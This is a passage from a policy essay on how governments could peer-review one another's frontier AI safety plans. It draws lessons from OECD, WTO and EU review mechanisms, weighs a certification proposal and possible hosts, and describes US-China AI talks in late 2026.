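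An AI secretariat could measure how much governments soften a draft's findings. If a draft has 20 findings and the editing session deletes 3 and removes the deadline from 5 others, governments have weakened 8 of the 20, or 40%. Some changes will be legitimate, such as when a government proves it sent a notice on time. The secretariat should therefore record a reason for each change and publish the count, even if some findings must stay secret.

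The OECD publishes its reports, but publishes a government's self-assessment only if that government agrees. For a compatibility review, the deadlines, contact points and promises to other countries have to be public, or at least available to every participating government, because a hospital regulator in country B can't plan around a finding that only country A has seen.

### The next round

The OECD asks governments to respond to an aid review within six months, and its staff return two to three years after the review meeting to discuss progress. It strongly encourages both steps but doesn't require them. Since plans for frontier AI can change within months, governments could respond to reviews of those plans within one month, and reviewers could check progress after six months.

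The WTO reviews the four largest traders, including the United States, China and the EU, every three years. It reviews the next 16 every five years and most others every seven. Reviewers of AI safety plans could save work in the same way, perhaps by examining countries with frontier developers every year and the rest less often.

The WTO also looks at the trading system as a whole. The *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* asks members to evaluate how each country's policies affect world trade, and the organisation's head publishes a yearly overview. The WTO states that this overview has "no legal effect on the rights and obligations of Members". A similar overview for AI could show each year where national plans conflict, leaving the detailed questions to the country reviews.

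The treaty expressly rules out using the reviews to enforce obligations or impose new ones. But the WTO settles disputes through a separate procedure, as Japan's economy ministry, METI, points out in its account of WTO monitoring. If a WTO member refuses to correct a rule that breaks the agreements, another member can bring a case against it. A government that failed to send AI warnings would face no such case, because it has made no binding promise to send them.

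### How many recommendations governments carry out

The EU comes closest to a review with penalties. Every year the European Commission checks each country against a scoreboard of about a dozen indicators, such as public debt, private debt and unemployment, each with its own threshold. For the current account, the limits are a deficit of 4% of output and a surplus of 6%, averaged over three years.

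Commission economists read the indicators together to decide which countries need an in-depth review, because crossing a threshold doesn't prove that a country has a problem. They then judge whether a country has no imbalance, an imbalance or an excessive one. Separately, the Commission proposes recommendations for every country, and ministers adopt them. If a euro country has an excessive imbalance and repeatedly fails to act, ministers can fine it up to 0.1% of its output a year.

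In the first ten years, the EU never opened the procedure that leads to a fine. Germany's current account surplus was above the limit for most of the 2010s, and the Commission found an imbalance but never called it excessive. A large country may not worry much about a penalty that other governments are unwilling to use against it.

The European Court of Auditors examined what happened to the recommendations of 2011 to 2018 in a 2020 report on this yearly cycle:

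| Progress | Share of recommendations |
|---|---|
| Full or substantial | 26% |
| Some | 44% |
| Limited or none | 30% |

Whether this is a poor result depends on how much credit "some progress" gets. The overall rate is 26% if it counts as nothing and 48% (26% + 22%) if it counts as half. The economists Zsolt Darvas and Álvaro Leandro, who also gave partial credit, calculated in 2015 that the rate had fallen from about 40% in 2011 to 29% in 2014. They measured progress after one year, while the auditors allowed several, which explains some of the difference.

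None of these rates measures how many reforms the review caused. If governments carried out 26 of 100 recommendations but would have made 15 of those reforms anyway, the review was responsible for 11. The rate also depends on how demanding the recommendations are, so a reviewer can raise it by recommending what a government has already announced.

### Whether a review without penalties is worth having

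Critics of unenforced reviews have good evidence. Most of the EU's recommendations were not substantially carried out, and the G20's surplus countries made only limited progress on the changes the IMF had asked for. In 2007 a team from the International Atomic Energy Agency told Japan it needed to clarify the roles of its two nuclear safety bodies. Japan created an independent regulator only in 2012, the year after the Fukushima accident.

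But the same evidence doesn't show that penalties would have worked better. Darvas and Leandro found that governments carried out OECD recommendations, which aren't backed by penalties, at about the same rate as the EU's. The EU's threat of fines was weak, so this is little evidence of how well a credible threat would work. The Financial Action Task Force's public lists seem to have changed laws, though nobody has shown that they reduced crime.

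When outsiders publicly shame a state, its conduct often gets worse, according to research described in CISAC's *State shaming often ineffective*. That research concerns human rights, where a leader may win support at home by defying foreigners. Criticism for missing a deadline for AI incident notices is less likely to provoke patriotic feeling, unless it comes from a rival.

Whether a government makes a requested change probably depends more on how much it would lose by doing so than on whether it faces a penalty for refusing. In the opening example, A loses almost nothing by giving early notice, and can ask B for the same favour. A review may be enough in this case, because A may not have noticed the problem. If B asked A to delay its leading developer's next model by three months, A would lose money and perhaps its lead, so a recommendation alone is unlikely to persuade it. Reviewers who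 combine both kinds of request in one success rate will learn little about either.

### Certifying national AI rules

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a review with a heavy penalty for failing. An International AI Organization would certify countries, rather than companies or models, if their rules and enforcement met international standards. To keep their certificates, countries might have to ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and perhaps exports of specialised chips to them.

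The penalty for staying out grows as more countries join. Suppose a country exports $10 billion of such goods a year and would have to spend $2 billion to meet the standards. If certified countries buy 10% of its exports, it risks losing $1 billion and will probably stay out. If they buy 60%, it risks losing $6 billion and has a good reason to join.

One objection is that governments don't agree on the standards. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* finds that almost all of the twenty cover the same subjects but differ in nearly everything else. Only the EU and South Korea use a numerical threshold to decide which models their rules cover. Treaty proposals also differ widely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals that would start to regulate at anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 training operations,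 a 10,000-fold range. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack) argues that a few major countries could start with minimum standards and let the trade rules attract others.

That reply works only if the founders include the United States and China. Without the United States, they would have to ban goods made with American AI, which their own companies use. If China stayed out, they would have to check a huge volume of imports for the use of Chinese models, including open ones that anyone can download and run. A government that expects to fail could also retaliate with its own trade restrictions.

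Another objection is that a certificate suggests more safety than anyone can promise. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that model tests can't yet certify that a system is safe. Trager and colleagues propose certifying the regulator instead, much as aviation auditors assess how a government oversees airlines but don't inspect every aircraft themselves. This is more realistic, but even a competent regulator depends on tests that may miss a dangerous ability.

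The proposal also excludes AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes, because these systems are expected to need different rules. The exclusion makes agreement easier, but a government could move a dangerous project into a defence ministry and keep its certificate.

Two other proposals put less weight on trade. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes an organisation that would set standards, help governments meet them and, if necessary, monitor compliance. The help could work as a reward, since countries with weak rules may otherwise lose access to powerful models. Scholefield and colleagues want a treaty under which a network of national institutes would audit developers and could pause a project if the risk was unacceptable. Reviewers would then have real power, though mostly over companies, and governments would have to accept that foreign institutes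 could stop a domestic project.

A full certification system seems infeasible for now, but governments could still adopt its focus on the regulator, and some already sign smaller agreements. The World Internet Conference's assessment, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, checks whether a country has signed an AI cooperation agreement with another government and whether it reviews foreign AI services before or after they enter its market.

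### Possible hosts

| Host | Members | Technical skill | Access to secret information | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Mostly rich countries, including the US but not China | Long experience of peer review; no model testing | Little on AI | Possible | Unlikely |
| International Network | The EU and nine countries, including the US but not China | The strongest on testing | Held by each institute separately | Possible for technical work | Unlikely without membership |
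| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 40 independent experts; all UN members | Strong on research; no model testing | None | Very unlikely | Likely |
| G20 in 2027 | Large economies, including the US and China | No staff of its own | Decided by each government | Uncertain | Possible |
| New institution | Its founders | To be built | Could be part of its founding agreement | Unlikely | Depends on who leads it |

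The last two columns are judgments based on what the governments have said and joined so far. Donald Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A voluntary review isn't regulation, but its supporters would have to convince him of that.

The OECD could start soonest, because it knows how to run peer reviews and already has a form for AI developers. But China is not a member, so OECD reviewers would see only one of the two plans whose compatibility matters most. China is also not a member of the International Network. The Network's members have learned to compare test results on models, but reviewing national policy could make their technical work more political, and some institutes might then share less.

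The UN includes every country, but neither its scientific panel nor its Global Dialogue has a mandate to examine national plans. The General Assembly set up the panel to summarise research without telling governments what to do, and the Dialogue is a yearly meeting. The United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026. China is friendlier to the UN, and the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), by a mainly Chinese writing group, calls for a UN-centred system. It also mentions China's proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Washington would probably see a review by that organization as Chinese-led, and Beijing would distrust one run by an American-led group.

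That leaves the G20 as the most promising place to agree on a first review. Both powers are members, and the G20 has reviewed economic plans this way before. Britain, which holds the presidency in 2027, has one of the best-funded testing institutes and wants AI to be a leading priority. The G20 would need somebody to do the work that the IMF did in the economic reviews. The International Network's institutes could handle the technical questions with Chinese experts, and OECD staff could help with the template. This arrangement would be clumsy, and China might reject either group. The reviews could also end with the British presidency unless the next host agreed to continue them.

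Governments are unlikely to share secret test results with dozens of other governments, whoever hosts the review. A second government could confirm that the tests exist, but the other countries would have to trust its judgment of the results.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China published separate statements on the dialogue and incident channel they agreed to in September, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The American statement refers to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese one to an "AI Dialogue", but both promise talks on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by or in November.

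| Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Dialogue | Launched, according to the US Treasury secretary; no published results |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September; still under construction on 11 November |
| Testing before release | The US expects to exchange best practices; no published schedule |
| Military decisions | The US says the leaders agreed that humans must stay involved; no written text |
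| Chips | New US restrictions on 16 November; China threatened countermeasures |

On 11 November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries were still creating the channel, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). He also warned against illusions about their differences. By the start of December, no announcement had come to light that the channel was open or that anybody had tested it.

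Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the meeting produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. A day later, Bessent told CNBC about the two leaders' understanding that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. VOA notes that neither government included this understanding in a written statement, so reviewers would have no text to compare with either country's plan.

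The dispute over chips could still interrupt this process. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and the trade truce between the countries expires in January.

### Whether two countries could go first

A review by the United States and China alone would not require finding a host, and it would cover the two countries that lead in frontier AI. It could start with the incident channel instead of their whole plans. The channel is a good subject because both leaders have already agreed to it and both countries would lose from a misunderstanding. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency.

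The first round could be small, and neither government would have to reveal anything about its models. Each would fill in the incident-reporting part of the template and answer the other's written questions. They would have to agree on which incidents count, which office answers the channel at night, and how soon a warning must arrive. Then each would send the other a test warning. They could publish how long the warnings took to arrive, for example 30 hours for the American message to reach the right Chinese office and 50 hours for the Chinese one to reach Washington, and repeat the drill six months later.

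The drill would test the connection between the governments, but each government also needs a way to learn of incidents. Delo reports that bills to establish oversight of advanced models and require incident reports have stalled in the US Congress. A review would at least make both governments write down where they expect to get their information. If the United States expects companies to volunteer it, China can decide how much to rely on that.

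Two rivals may also be poorly placed to review each other, because either could use a question to look for weaknesses, or break off the review to punish the other in a dispute over chips. A third country that both trust could hold the answers, time the drills and release the results only when both sets were complete. Singapore might be acceptable, although it has signed the Call for Control and has its own interest in receiving warnings.

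Other countries would gain little from a channel that links only Washington and Beijing. In the opening example, B has no frontier developer and would still not have received its warning. In their first agreement, the two governments could allow each other to warn any country whose systems are at risk without asking permission first.
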